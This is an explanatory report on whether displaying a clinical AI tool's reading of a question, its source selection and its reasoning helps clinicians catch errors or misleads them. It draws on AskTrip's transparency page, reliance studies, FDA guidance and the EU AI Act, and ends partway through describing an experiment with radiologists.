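# Does showing how an AI system read a question help clinicians catch its errors, or mislead them?

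## What an AI tool can show about how it read a question

A clinical question-answering tool takes a clinician's question in everyday language, searches medical literature and writes an answer with references. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text of its own. Some also show part of the process, such as a restatement of the question, the searches, the reasons for keeping some documents and dropping others, or a chain of reasoning that leads to the recommendation. Developers offer these displays so that clinicians can catch errors before acting on them. Critics answer that a fluent account may only make a wrong answer more convincing. The dispute is hard to settle in general because the displays differ in what they contain and in what a reader has to know to find a mistake in them.

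### From question to answer

Clinicians used to have to turn a clinical problem into search terms themselves before they could look it up in the medical literature. *Translating Clinical Questions by Physicians Into Searchable Queries* (Seguin, Haynes and colleagues, 2020) places this step before any use of the evidence. Textbooks recommend a format for it, PICO, which breaks a clinical question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome, but few clinicians seem to use it. In *Understanding the Experiences of Clinicians Accessing Electronic Databases to Search for Evidence* (2023), a study of searches about pain management, 2 of 37 clinicians said they framed their questions this way.

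An AI tool takes over the translation and has to work from whatever the clinician types. Trip Database's *what rejected questions tell us about how were judging clinicians* (2026) describes about fifty questions that AskTrip, the clinical search engine's question-answering service, had refused. Most were fragments, shorthand, sentences full of typing errors, or Spanish without its accents, rather than unsafe or off-topic questions. One user had typed only "Oculogyric Crisis", the name of a spasm that forces the eyes upward.

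The tool first interprets the question. It determines the topic, the patient and what the clinician wants to know, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a risk, and it usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries. A mistake at this stage affects every later step, even if the tool carries out those steps well.

The next stage is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents before it writes. Some searches match keywords, while vector searches compare texts by similarity of meaning, and both kinds miss papers. When jrbtrip, who writes Trip's blog, compared three methods on ten questions, the existing keyword search found 38 references and two newer methods found six that it had missed. A search also can't find papers that aren't in the system's collection. Trip holds about 20% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and one user whose answer had only three references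 sent in relevant papers from the other 80%.

The tool selects documents to use from those it has found, and errors at this step concern quality as much as relevance. The researcher Luis Carlos Saiz complained to Trip about an answer on knee osteoarthritis that cited two systematic reviews (studies that gather all the trials on a question). The reviews included a trial with a serious flaw. The trial's published paper reported a different main outcome from the one the investigators had registered beforehand, and when Saiz and his colleagues restored the registered outcome, the benefit disappeared.

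Last, the tool writes the answer, and it may misreport its sources or invent them. Trip Database's *quality and asktrip problematic answers* (2025) reports one AskTrip answer with fictitious citations and another that cited a study of non-human subjects without making that clear.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured performance at the later stages. Eighteen medical experts examined answers to 200 questions from two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The search supplied 16 passages per question. The experts judged 22% of these relevant, and for 31% of the questions they found no relevant passage at all. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers about 6% less often with the search than without it. Newer models have replaced both of these, and the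 study used a single standard search method, so its rates are a poor guide to a product on sale in 2026. The experts scored the search, the selection and the answer, but not the interpretation of the question, which is the subject of this section.

### Four kinds of display

One of the questions that AskTrip refused came from a clinician who wanted the oral replacement dose for a patient whose vitamin B12 level was 186 because of metformin, a diabetes drug. The table shows invented examples of what a tool might display for that question.

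| Display | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation display | How the system understood the question: a restatement, a question category or a breakdown into elements | "Treatment question: what oral dose of vitamin B12 suits an adult with deficiency due to metformin?" |
| Source-selection explanation | Which documents the system found, kept or dropped, and on what grounds | "Kept two guidelines on B12 deficiency. Dropped a trial of injections, because the question concerns oral treatment." |
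| Reasoning display | Text that the user sees as the steps from question to answer | "Metformin reduces the absorption of B12. A small share of a large dose still gets through. High-dose tablets can therefore work." |
| Confidence label | A word, colour or score for how far to trust the answer | "Confidence: moderate" |

A tool can offer several of these at once, as AskTrip has done since June 2026, when Trip Database (2026) announced a page showing the steps behind each answer. The simplest way to show an interpretation is in a single line. In its post on the refused questions, Trip proposes putting "I've read your question as: …" before the answer so that the clinician can correct the reading. The argument for this is that a tool that silently rewrites a question makes a clinical interpretation on the user's behalf.

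### How a tool can misread a question

A system misreads a question when it answers a different question from the one the user meant. The answer may be accurate, up to date and well referenced for that other question, so a clinician who checks the references will find nothing wrong.

Real questions often leave room for different readings. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) let health professionals question a database of intensive-care records in ordinary language, which a language model translated into database code. In the version where the model could ask for clarification, it did so for 24.8% of the questions that users composed freely (40 of 161), against 1.8% of the fully specified questions that the investigators had prepared (1 of 56). The logs come from only 21 people and concern patient records, not the literature, and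 a request for clarification shows only that the model classed something as unclear. Even so, the gap suggests that tests built from fully specified questions miss most of the ambiguity in real ones.

Some wrong results in that study did not come from misreading the question. The investigators could judge 186 results from the physicians' open-ended conversations and found 52 of them wrong. About a third of the errors came from matching names, as when a search for epinephrine also matched norepinephrine. In such a case, a restatement of the question would have looked correct.

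A tool can misread the category of a question. The query "Oculogyric Crisis" doesn't specify a category, so the clinician may want the causes of the spasm, the signs that distinguish it from a seizure, or the drug that stops it. A tool can also misread a question written as a full sentence. When a clinician asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the tool may return good evidence that the drug works.

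The tool can also drop a constraint. One of the refused Spanish questions asked for alternatives to Septrim, a brand of the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, for a patient with a bloodstream infection with the bacterium *Listeria* and an allergy to penicillins. If the tool loses the allergy, the natural answer is ampicillin, which is a penicillin. If it loses the request for alternatives, the natural answer is Septrim. The clinician would notice at once in this case, but often the answer gives her no clue. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for querying a table of 159 records of cancer immunotherapy trials. They point out that a dropped condition changes, without warning, which trials the system returns, and they regard a missing trial as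 a more serious error than a wrong label. A reader can check a label against the source value beside it, but she cannot see that a trial is missing.

The model in the hospital-records study sometimes also added conditions that the user had never stated. In one case it required the time of a drug order to match the time of its administration exactly, which excluded the vast majority of valid records.

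Some questions rest on a false assumption, which a tool accepts if it simply answers. For *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,012 questions about common medicines from the related questions that Google suggests to searchers. They used GPT-5 to classify the questions, and it labelled 16.1% as resting on a false assumption. One example is "Why is metformin banned in the US?", when metformin is widely prescribed there. On 359 of the clearest cases, GPT-5 dealt properly with the false assumption 91% of the time and GPT-4o 86%, while five of the open models did so less than half the time. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, and the researchers checked its grading against human judgements. The questions come from public searches, and clinicians presumably hold fewer false beliefs about drugs. Accepting a false assumption fits the definition of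 a misreading only loosely, because the asker meant what she typed, and a restatement that repeats her assumption will look right to her.

A tool may also start with the right question and then drift away from it. After repeated complaints from users, Trip Database named this problem "intent drift" and reworked AskTrip's instructions to reduce it. Trip links it particularly to complex, ambiguous or clinically messy questions but has published no figures. Drift has more chances to occur in a conversation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, about a quarter of the wrong results involved an error from earlier in the exchange. Once the model had defined a group of patients wrongly, it often kept using that definition without rechecking it. Showing the tool's interpretation only at the start would not reveal this.

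### The achondroplasia question

A compound question asks two or more questions in one sentence, and the tool may blend them. One example is AskTrip's 20,000th question, from June 2026: "What are the differential diagnoses for achondroplasia in paediatric patients with chronic constipation?" Achondroplasia is an inherited disorder of bone growth that causes short limbs. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain what the doctor sees. Trip Database's *20000 questions in and one worth a second look* (2026) lists three things the asker could have meant.

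The clinician may want to know which other disorders of bone growth resemble achondroplasia. The candidates include hypochondroplasia, thanatophoric dysplasia and pseudoachondroplasia, and doctors confuse them mainly early in life, before X-rays show the full picture. Or she may want the possible causes of chronic constipation in a child, which is a gastroenterology question. The classic task there is to distinguish functional constipation, which has no underlying disease, from Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Or she may have a patient with achondroplasia and want to know why this child is constipated. A narrowed spinal canal, or a narrowed opening at the base of the skull, may be affecting the nerves that serve the child's bowel.

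Each reading has its own body of evidence, and Trip notes that hardly any guideline or review covers the exact intersection. A search on the whole sentence is therefore likely to return papers on its parts. Trip worries that a tool will combine some bone disorders from one literature with some bowel disorders from the other in a single list. Every entry could be a real condition with a real reference, so a clinician who checked each one against a textbook might find no error, even though the list as a whole answers none of the three questions. Trip sees two honest options. The tool can choose the most likely reading and state that choice, or it can answer more than one reading separately. Trip does not report which reading AskTrip took.

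How a tool displays its interpretation matters a lot. A full restatement, such as "I have read your question as: what causes constipation in a child who has achondroplasia?", gives a single reading, and a clinician who meant something else can reject it in seconds. A breakdown into elements, such as "Population: children with chronic constipation. Condition: achondroplasia", might not help her, because it only sorts the words of the question into categories, and she could accept it whichever of the three readings she had in mind.

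### Following the system and overriding it

A display is worth including if it improves what clinicians do with answers. The outcome depends on whether the system is right and whether the clinician accepts its answer.

| | User follows the system | User overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance: she acts on a correct answer | Underreliance: she discards a correct answer |
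| **System is wrong** | Overreliance: she acts on an error | Appropriate reliance: she stops an error |

Appropriate reliance covers two of the four outcomes: following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of overreliance. A clinician can also check an answer carefully and still accept a wrong one because she lacks the knowledge to spot the error. An experiment has to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because a display that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce the first and increase the second without improving their judgement.

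False confidence is a rise in the user's confidence larger than her check can justify. It isn't in the table because it concerns what she feels rather than what she does. Suppose the clinician with the B12 question reads the restatement, recognises her own question and feels much surer of the dose in the answer. She has ruled out the possibility that the tool was answering a different question, but she still doesn't know whether the guideline is current or whether the tool copied the dose correctly.

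### Checking a reading and checking reasoning

A clinician's chance of catching an error depends on what she can compare the display with. With an interpretation display, she compares the tool's reading of her question with what she meant. A student can do this as well as a professor, because each knows whether she was asking about oral treatment. With a reasoning display, she has to compare each step with medical knowledge. She has to know, for example, whether metformin reduces the absorption of B12 and whether enough of a large oral dose is absorbed to correct a level of 186. People often consult a tool because they do not know such things.

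Explanations of why a tool chose or dropped a source require both kinds of check. A clinician can tell whether the tool was right to drop a trial of injections because she knows what she meant to ask, but she needs to know something about trials to judge whether it was right to drop one for weak methods.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because people do not always have a finished question in mind. One physician in the hospital-records study said that follow-up questions help users understand what they meant to ask. Of the 42 exchanges in which the tool asked for clarification, 27 were about clinical concepts or how hospital records store them. For instance, a question about potassium chloride "prescriptions" could refer to the doctor's order or to the administration of the drug. A physician can say which she meant once somebody points out the difference, but she could easily miss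 it in a restatement that repeats her word.

Most experiments on explanations and reliance test whether participants can check an AI's output against medical knowledge. Typically, investigators show a participant cases, each with a recommendation and a rationale, and count how often she follows the recommendations they have made wrong. Because the question comes from the investigators, she can't compare the display with what she meant to ask. Her failure to spot a faulty rationale is therefore weak evidence about whether she would spot a misreading of her own question.

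## A worked example from a clinical search tool

Since June 2026, every AskTrip answer has come with a "Transparency" button that opens a separate page showing, in nine steps, how the tool got from the question to the answer. On its blog, Trip Database goes through the page for the question "What is the evidence for transurethral water-jet ablation (Aquablation) in benign prostatic hyperplasia?" Benign prostatic hyperplasia (BPH) is a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate that can obstruct the flow of urine. In Aquablation, a surgeon reaches the prostate through the urethra and removes the excess tissue with a robotically guided jet of water.

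Trip chose this example and calls the question simple, so it probably shows the tool at its best. The example is still good for trying out the check because Trip gives counts for almost every step and one item in the interpretation looks wrong.

### From 292 results to eight references

AskTrip first assigns the question a "clinical intent" and breaks it into elements such as the population and the intervention. It then searches in five ways. Broad keyword searches use phrases close to ordinary language, such as "Aquablation vs other treatments for BPH", while focused ones use narrower terms such as "efficacy" and "recurrence". A third set follows PubMed's conventions, including its standard subject headings. The vector search uses the clinician's question exactly as typed. The fifth search draws on similar questions that users have asked before.

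| Stage | Documents | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 292 | 107 from the vector search, 77 from broad keyword searches, 75 from focused keyword searches, 33 from similar questions |
| Left after removal of duplicates | 202 | 90 repeats removed |
| Relevance score of 6 or more | 65 | 11 scored 10, 22 scored 9, 13 scored 8, 12 scored 7 and 7 scored 6 |
| Prioritised | 26 | 6 "essential", 14 "desirable", 6 "other" |
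| Used for extracting evidence | 10 | None skipped |
| Cited in the answer | 8 | Median publication year 2025 |

AskTrip normally keeps a document only if its relevance score is at least 6. It can also keep a guideline that scores 5, because guidelines may matter to a clinician even when their wording does not closely match her question. It then sorts the documents it keeps into three groups. The "essential" group is for sources such as guidelines and systematic reviews, the "desirable" group is for trials and other good primary research, and the third group is for case reports, opinion pieces and background material.

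AskTrip labels the type, quality and directness of each document it extracts evidence from. In the example, it classed several sources as direct evidence on Aquablation and one, an amendment to an American Urological Association guideline, as indirect. In the eighth step, it rated its confidence in the answer as high. Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* reports that at least one clinician has since misread this kind of label. The ninth step lists the cited documents, with links.

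The PubMed searches found another 53 results, not counted in the 292, and AskTrip held them in reserve. jrbtrip's *When feedback becomes product development* explains that this is done for speed. An earlier version looked outside Trip's own collection only near the end and then had to start again, which almost doubled the response time. The tool now searches PubMed from the start but uses the results only if Trip's collection supplies too few relevant papers or too few of them reach the final answer. A clinician who asks what the evidence is may well want to know that 53 results went unused. The page shows that number, which an ordinary reference list would not.

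### The category

AskTrip labeled the clinical intent of the Aquablation question "Outlook & Future Care". It recorded patients with BPH as the population, BPH as the condition, Aquablation as the intervention, "treatment" as the phase and "evidence" as the outcome.

A clinician who checks this will find the condition and the procedure correct, but the category, "Outlook", is odd. Outlook is an everyday word for prognosis, the likely course of an illness, whereas she asked for evidence on a treatment, and the tool itself recorded the phase as treatment. When Trip Database analysed AskTrip's first 10,000 questions, it counted treatment and management as one type, which made up between a third and a half of the total. Prognosis was a separate type, even rarer than diagnosis. The Aquablation question belongs under treatment in that scheme.

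Trip does not define the category or comment on it in its walk-through. AskTrip may have misfiled the question, or the category could be wider than its name suggests. If it covers whatever happens to a patient after a procedure, such as how long the benefit lasts, the label would be defensible. It is also unclear whether the category affects anything. Trip Database mentions work on recognising types of question at the "routing stage" in its post on the 20,000th question, so the type may determine how AskTrip handles a question. But that remark was about compound questions, and Trip does not connect it with this category.

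The clinician knows what she meant, but that doesn't help her much here because she doesn't know how the tool uses its term. If the page had given the reading as a sentence, such as "You want to know how patients fare in the years after Aquablation", she could have accepted or rejected it at once.

### The elements

The breakdown into elements has a different weakness. In PICO, the outcome is something a study measures, such as urinary symptoms or the need for a second operation. The clinician had not named one, and AskTrip entered the word "evidence" from her question instead. The population and the condition repeat each other, and Trip lists no comparison.

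The tool did choose outcomes and a comparison, but they appear in the second step, among the searches. The focused searches included "symptom improvement" and "quality of life", and one of the broad searches compared Aquablation with other treatments. The documents the tool extracted compared the procedure with transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), an established operation that cuts tissue away through the urethra. A clinician who reads only the first step would therefore miss the choices she has most reason to check. If she were worried about bleeding, for example, she would need to check the search terms. Trip's partial list of these includes none for harms, although some of the extracted documents did cover safety.

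AskTrip also marks each element as explicit or implied. Explicit elements come straight from the user's words. The tool adds implied elements because, according to Trip, the question makes no sense without them. Trip does not report how the elements of the Aquablation question were marked. Marking them is sensible because it shows users what the tool inferred. Suppose a paediatrician asks for an antibiotic dose and forgets to mention that the patient is a child. If the tool displayed "Population: adults (implied)", she would have a good chance of noticing the error, which would be easier to miss without the mark.

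### What a wrong category could have changed

If "Outlook & Future Care" was a misreading, it probably did little damage at the search stage. The vector search used the original question, so the interpretation could not affect its results, and it found 23 of the 26 documents that AskTrip went on to prioritise. The focused keyword searches found 21 of the 26 and the broad ones found 18, with heavy overlap between the searches. Even if the wrong category had made every rewritten query useless, AskTrip would have lost at most three of the 26.

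The queries contain two possible traces of the label, the phrase "long-term results" and the term "recurrence". Neither is proof, because a urologist asking about a BPH treatment also wants to know whether the symptoms come back, and one group of reviews that AskTrip cited concerned how often patients need another procedure.

However, the figure of 23 out of 26 covers only the documents that remained after scoring, and the interpretation may have influenced the scoring. Trip does not specify whether AskTrip scores documents against the user's own words or its interpretation of them. If it uses the interpretation, a tool that interprets the question as one about prognosis could score a ten-year follow-up study above a trial against TURP, and a different 26 documents would rank highest. It is also unclear whether AskTrip uses the user's words or its interpretation when it extracts evidence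 and writes the answer.

The evidence Trip describes covers symptom relief, safety, sexual function and the comparison with TURP. These topics all suit a question about treatment, which suggests that the tool searched for the right material. Trip could check this by running the question again with the category changed to treatment and comparing the documents, but it does not report having done so.

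The same protection is not guaranteed for other questions. "Aquablation" is a rare and distinctive word, which makes relevant papers easy to find by any method. Trip Database's *How AskTrip's new search finds more relevant evidence* reports a ten-question comparison of three search methods, in which the vector search found 22 references, the fewest of the three. The two keyword searches together found all but two of those. These numbers are rough because there were so few questions, but they are no reason to expect a vector search to supply nearly all the documents every time.

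Searching with the user's own words can make the search depend less on a single choice of term. In a trial of a vector search of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers, jrbtrip typed "Creatine use and cognitive ability" and got a relevant systematic review as the first result. Trip's keyword search missed that review until he changed "ability" to "function". But a vector search can return results on neighbouring subjects. When Trip Database tested methods that combined vector and keyword search, a query for "asthma" brought up pages on allergies and anaphylaxis, and the plain keyword search did better. If the question is ambiguous, as the one about achondroplasia was, searching with the original wording keeps the ambiguity.

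### Checking the choice of documents

The later steps are harder for a clinician to check. AskTrip gave 33 documents a relevance score of 9 or 10 but prioritised only 26, so it left out at least seven of the 33. It also kept six from the lowest group, which covers case reports, opinion and background. There may be a good reason for this, since a relevant paper can be weak or out of date, but Trip doesn't give its rule for choosing the 26 or explain how it cut them to 10.

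The eight cited documents raise a similar puzzle. Only six of the 26 were in the "essential" group, so at least two of the citations must have come from lower groups. Yet Trip lists only guidelines, systematic reviews and evidence-review material as cited sources, and it describes these as typical of the "essential" group. Perhaps AskTrip ranked some of the reviews lower because of their quality. Readers can notice the mismatch, but the walk-through doesn't give the reason for it.

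She has to open the sources to judge the selection properly. One cited item was evidence-review material from NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England. NICE's *Interventional procedure overview of transurethral water-jet ablation for lower urinary tract symptoms* shows what she might learn from a document of this kind. It covers about 3,300 patients, and its main sources overlap. They include a randomised trial, reported in two publications, and a pooled analysis of four trials that includes that same trial. The pooled analysis also includes a trial without a comparison group, which the overview lists as a separate source too.

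AskTrip removes duplicates because, as Trip points out, a document that three searches find is still only one piece of evidence. But different reviews can rely on the same trial, so "multiple systematic reviews and guidelines" may sound like more independent support than there is. A reader could not tell this from the number of citations or the label "direct". She would have to open the reviews, compare the trials in them and know why the overlap matters. This takes training and time, whereas she could check the procedure's name in the first step at a glance.

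### Other ways to establish what the user means

AskTrip shows how it interpreted a question only if the user clicks a button, and Trip doesn't describe any way to edit the interpretation. A user who disagrees with it can use "Explore further" to ask follow-up questions, request clarification or challenge the answer, but by then AskTrip has already searched and written an answer based on that interpretation. Other tools, and other parts of Trip, deal with misreadings earlier.

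Trip's ordinary search returns a list of documents instead of a written answer, and the user writes the query herself. Trip gives the example of a clinician who wants to know whether oral or intravenous iron is better for people over 65 and who starts with "iron deficiency AND elderly". The query leaves out the comparison, so some of the results will not address it. Because no hidden step rewrites her search terms, she can see the omission and change the terms as often as she likes. But she has to turn her question into search terms herself, which AskTrip was meant to do for her.

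Medscape AI, the question-answering tool of the medical website Medscape, takes questions in ordinary language, as AskTrip does. In its help pages, Medscape suggests that users mention the kind of information they want, such as "differential diagnosis", "workup" or "treatment options". A clinician who does this chooses the category herself, in words she understands. If she were asking about Aquablation, she could type "treatment options" and leave less for the tool to infer. The tool also remembers the conversation, so she can add to the question without repeating the details. But the suggestion helps only users who know their question is unclear. The person who typed just "Oculogyric Crisis" into AskTrip might have left the category out in Medscape AI too.

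Trip Database's *Could AI help people find more of the right evidence on Trip?* describes a third approach, which Trip is trying out for its ordinary search. After a first search, the tool would suggest aspects of the topic and let the user select one. Someone who searches for "prostate cancer screening" might choose between benefits and harms, screening tests, guidelines, and people at higher risk. The tool would then run further searches on that aspect and reorder the results. The user would see the possible readings by default and decide between them, which AskTrip's page doesn't allow.

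Trip's first example also shows that the right reading does not guarantee the right documents. The user chose the aspect of people at increased risk. The third result of the narrower search was about treating men who already had high-risk prostate cancer, and the fourth was about screening for pancreatic cancer. Both matched words in the query. A display of the interpretation would still have been correct, because the user had picked it herself. Merging the lists and having an AI model rerank them helped. A study of screening in people with inherited BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of cancer, rose to fourth, from 54th and 92nd in the separate searches. Trip worked through these examples partly by hand and does not claim that an automatic version would do as well.

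### What Trip has learned from its users

Everything known about the Aquablation example comes from Trip, the company that makes the tool. Trip argues that the transparency page makes it easier to spot a misread question, a weak search or an answer that goes further than its evidence, but it reports no test of whether users do spot these problems. Such a test would have to include answers with known errors and record how many of those errors users found with and without the page.

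Trip asked volunteers to try the new version before its release. Trip Database's *AskTrip Phase Two Testing* reports that volunteers in the second round liked the visual display of the process but wanted a clearer idea of how far along the tool was. This feedback is useful for designing a progress indicator, but it has no bearing on whether the display helps clinicians catch errors. When Trip Database announced the upgrade, it gave another reason for openness, that understanding the process "improves trust", but a page could improve trust without helping anyone find a mistake.

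The complaints that Trip received before the upgrade are more informative. About 15% of several hundred pieces of feedback on AskTrip's answers were low ratings. One of the most common frustrations was asking about a particular population, drug comparison or route of administration and getting a general discussion of the topic. These users noticed the problem without a transparency page, just by reading the answer. Trip suspects that dissatisfied people are more likely to write in, so the 15% probably overstates dissatisfaction. It could just as well understate how often answers drift from the question, because users don't report misreadings they haven't noticed.

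In a more recent post on its own blog, Trip examined AskTrip's answers to three questions about sexual and reproductive rights. One question was about how these rights compare across countries. The answer mainly covered access to sexual health services and their quality, with a caveat that many of the studies did not compare legal frameworks. Trip concluded that the retrieved material largely answered "a neighbouring question". AskTrip may have interpreted the question correctly but retrieved documents about something else. If so, the first step of the transparency page would have shown no error, and the labels for direct and indirect evidence in the seventh step would have been a better place to look. Trip found the fault by reading the answers, and its account does not mention the transparency page.

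## The case for showing the working

Readers can sometimes tell from an answer alone that something has gone wrong, as AskTrip's users did when they asked about a particular population and got a general discussion. The case for showing the working rests on errors they can't detect this way. Suppose a clinician asks whether a blood thinner prevents strokes in a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who is on dialysis. The tool drops the word "dialysis" and finds three large trials, none of which enrolled patients on dialysis. It answers that the drug reduces the risk of stroke and cites all three. If a line above the answer read "Population: adults with atrial fibrillation", she could see that the tool had left out dialysis.

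Some tool makers, researchers on explainable AI and regulators hold versions of this view. They can all point out that a wrong answer may look right and that the working may show the mistake. Both points are about the tool, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a busy clinician opens the working, recognises the mistake and changes her decision.

Trip Database presents its transparency page as a reply to the complaint that clinical AI is a "black box", a system that shows users nothing between the question and the answer. Trip addresses librarians and evidence specialists as well as clinicians, which strengthens its argument because a few careful readers can help all the others. If a hospital librarian checks twenty answers and finds that the tool keeps dropping the patient's age, she can report it, and a repair would protect people who never opened the page. For that reason alone,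 the display could be worth building even if only one reader in a hundred uses it, though the repair would come too late for a clinician who has already acted on a wrong answer.

### The duty to check

Researchers on explainable AI, which aims to make a system's output understandable to its users, also make an argument about responsibility. A clinician is responsible for what she prescribes, whichever tool she consulted. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, argue that an opaque system prevents her from fulfilling her ethical duty to verify and leaves her liable for errors she cannot examine. They borrow the term "liability sink" for someone who is blamed for a fault she could neither understand nor prevent.

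If a hospital holds a doctor responsible for a decision, it arguably owes her a view of the basis for it, just as it owes her the patient's test results. This argument doesn't depend on how many errors clinicians catch. But showing the tool's working protects her only if she can use it to find errors. Once she has been shown it, she can no longer say she had no way to check. If the display runs to nine steps and she has four minutes, she may well miss the error anyway, and it is now easier to blame her for it.

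Zhu and colleagues designed and tested a tool for this kind of checking. AICare estimates a patient's risk from hospital records, and the study used it for people with end-stage kidney disease and pregnant women who might give birth early. In early interviews with the developers, clinicians had rejected a bare risk score because it did not show how the illness had progressed. AICare therefore plots the risk over successive visits, lists the factors that contributed most, compares the patient with others and adds a written recommendation from a language model.

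Sixteen clinicians worked both with AICare and in a baseline condition. With the tool, they reported a lower workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Even so, a critic of such displays would expect confidence to rise while accuracy stayed the same. The clinicians may have been underconfident to begin with, so their added confidence isn't necessarily misplaced.

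Senior clinicians questioned the data more actively than junior ones, which Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification". Junior clinicians interacted with the tool less and used it mainly to structure their own analysis. The argument for inspectability depends on people behaving like the senior clinicians, who had the most medical knowledge to check against. Zhu and colleagues also concede that the usual explanation, a list of the factors that influenced a prediction, often adds mental effort without helping people detect errors.

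### Independent review in US law

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts a program from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The program must not process medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published studies. It must support a health professional or offer her recommendations. Its maker must also intend it to let her independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the fourth condition Criterion 4.

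The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says that the version of 6 January replaced guidance from 2022. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes a minor correction issued on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and that the agency did not ask for public comment first. The guidance is not binding. However, the condition about independent review is in the statute, so the FDA can reinterpret it but cannot remove it.

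Two of the FDA's examples show what it expects software to disclose. In one, a program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The FDA would not treat this as a device if the program identifies the diagnosis and patient details it used in the search, explains how it selected the studies, gives access to the full reports with a short summary of each study's strength, and shows which studies matched the patient best. In the other, a program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but the FDA would regulate it as a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the closest matches.

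The FDA mostly asks for a source-selection explanation here. The nearest thing to an interpretation display is the list of inputs, which would show, for instance, that the program had searched for the wrong cancer. But the FDA's examples mostly concern software that takes data from a patient's record, and none involves a question typed in ordinary language. The FDA also does not ask developers to restate the user's question. Criterion 4 arguably implies that they should, since a clinician can hardly review the basis of an answer without knowing which question the tool answered, but the FDA has not said so explicitly.

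The FDA assumes that a professional with enough information, time and training will form her own judgement. In the chemotherapy example, the developer meets this condition if the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and because automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A family doctor may not have time to open three trial reports in a ten-minute appointment, even though most decisions made in one are not emergencies.

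The FDA advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant details first, and notes that some may need to test whether users can work with the display. It does not ask them to measure how many errors users find, so a program could satisfy the guidance with a complete, well-organised display that doesn't help users catch mistakes.

The assumption matters because an exempt program does not go through FDA device review, so the clinician's own check takes the place of the regulator's. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some programs that offer a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees one option has no alternatives to compare it with, so more depends on her review of the basis for it.

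### Transparency and oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers instead of offering them an exemption, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on transparency, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it might cause harm.

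Much of this information concerns the system in general. If a hospital learns from the instructions that a tool gives the wrong dose in 3% of cases, it can decide whether to buy the tool, but a doctor still can't tell whether the dose on her screen is wrong. Article 13 also covers information that helps to explain the output, but only "where applicable", and the developer has considerable freedom over its form. An interpretation display would be one way to help users interpret an answer, but the article does not specifically require one.

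Article 14 concerns human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse that output. They must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. In a hospital, this could mean a warning on the screen or a training session.

Article 13 presupposes that people who understand a system's output will use it appropriately, although a clinician can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong recommendation. Article 14 presupposes that knowing about automation bias makes people less prone to it. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or any other measure of how well oversight works in practice.

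Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which include medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

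The duties for medical software could change again before 2028. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written by the law firm Taylor Wessing before the final vote, describes a separate proposal to make the EU's device rules the main framework for such products. A tool that only answers questions from published literature might not be a high-risk system, and then neither article would apply to it.

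### An experiment with 101 radiologists

The assumption behind these laws needs evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they see the working. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best available evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

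Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. Twenty-four had no AI advice, and another 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. Thirty saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, ranked, with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The investigators left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. They ran the experiment in November and December 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which newer models have since surpassed.

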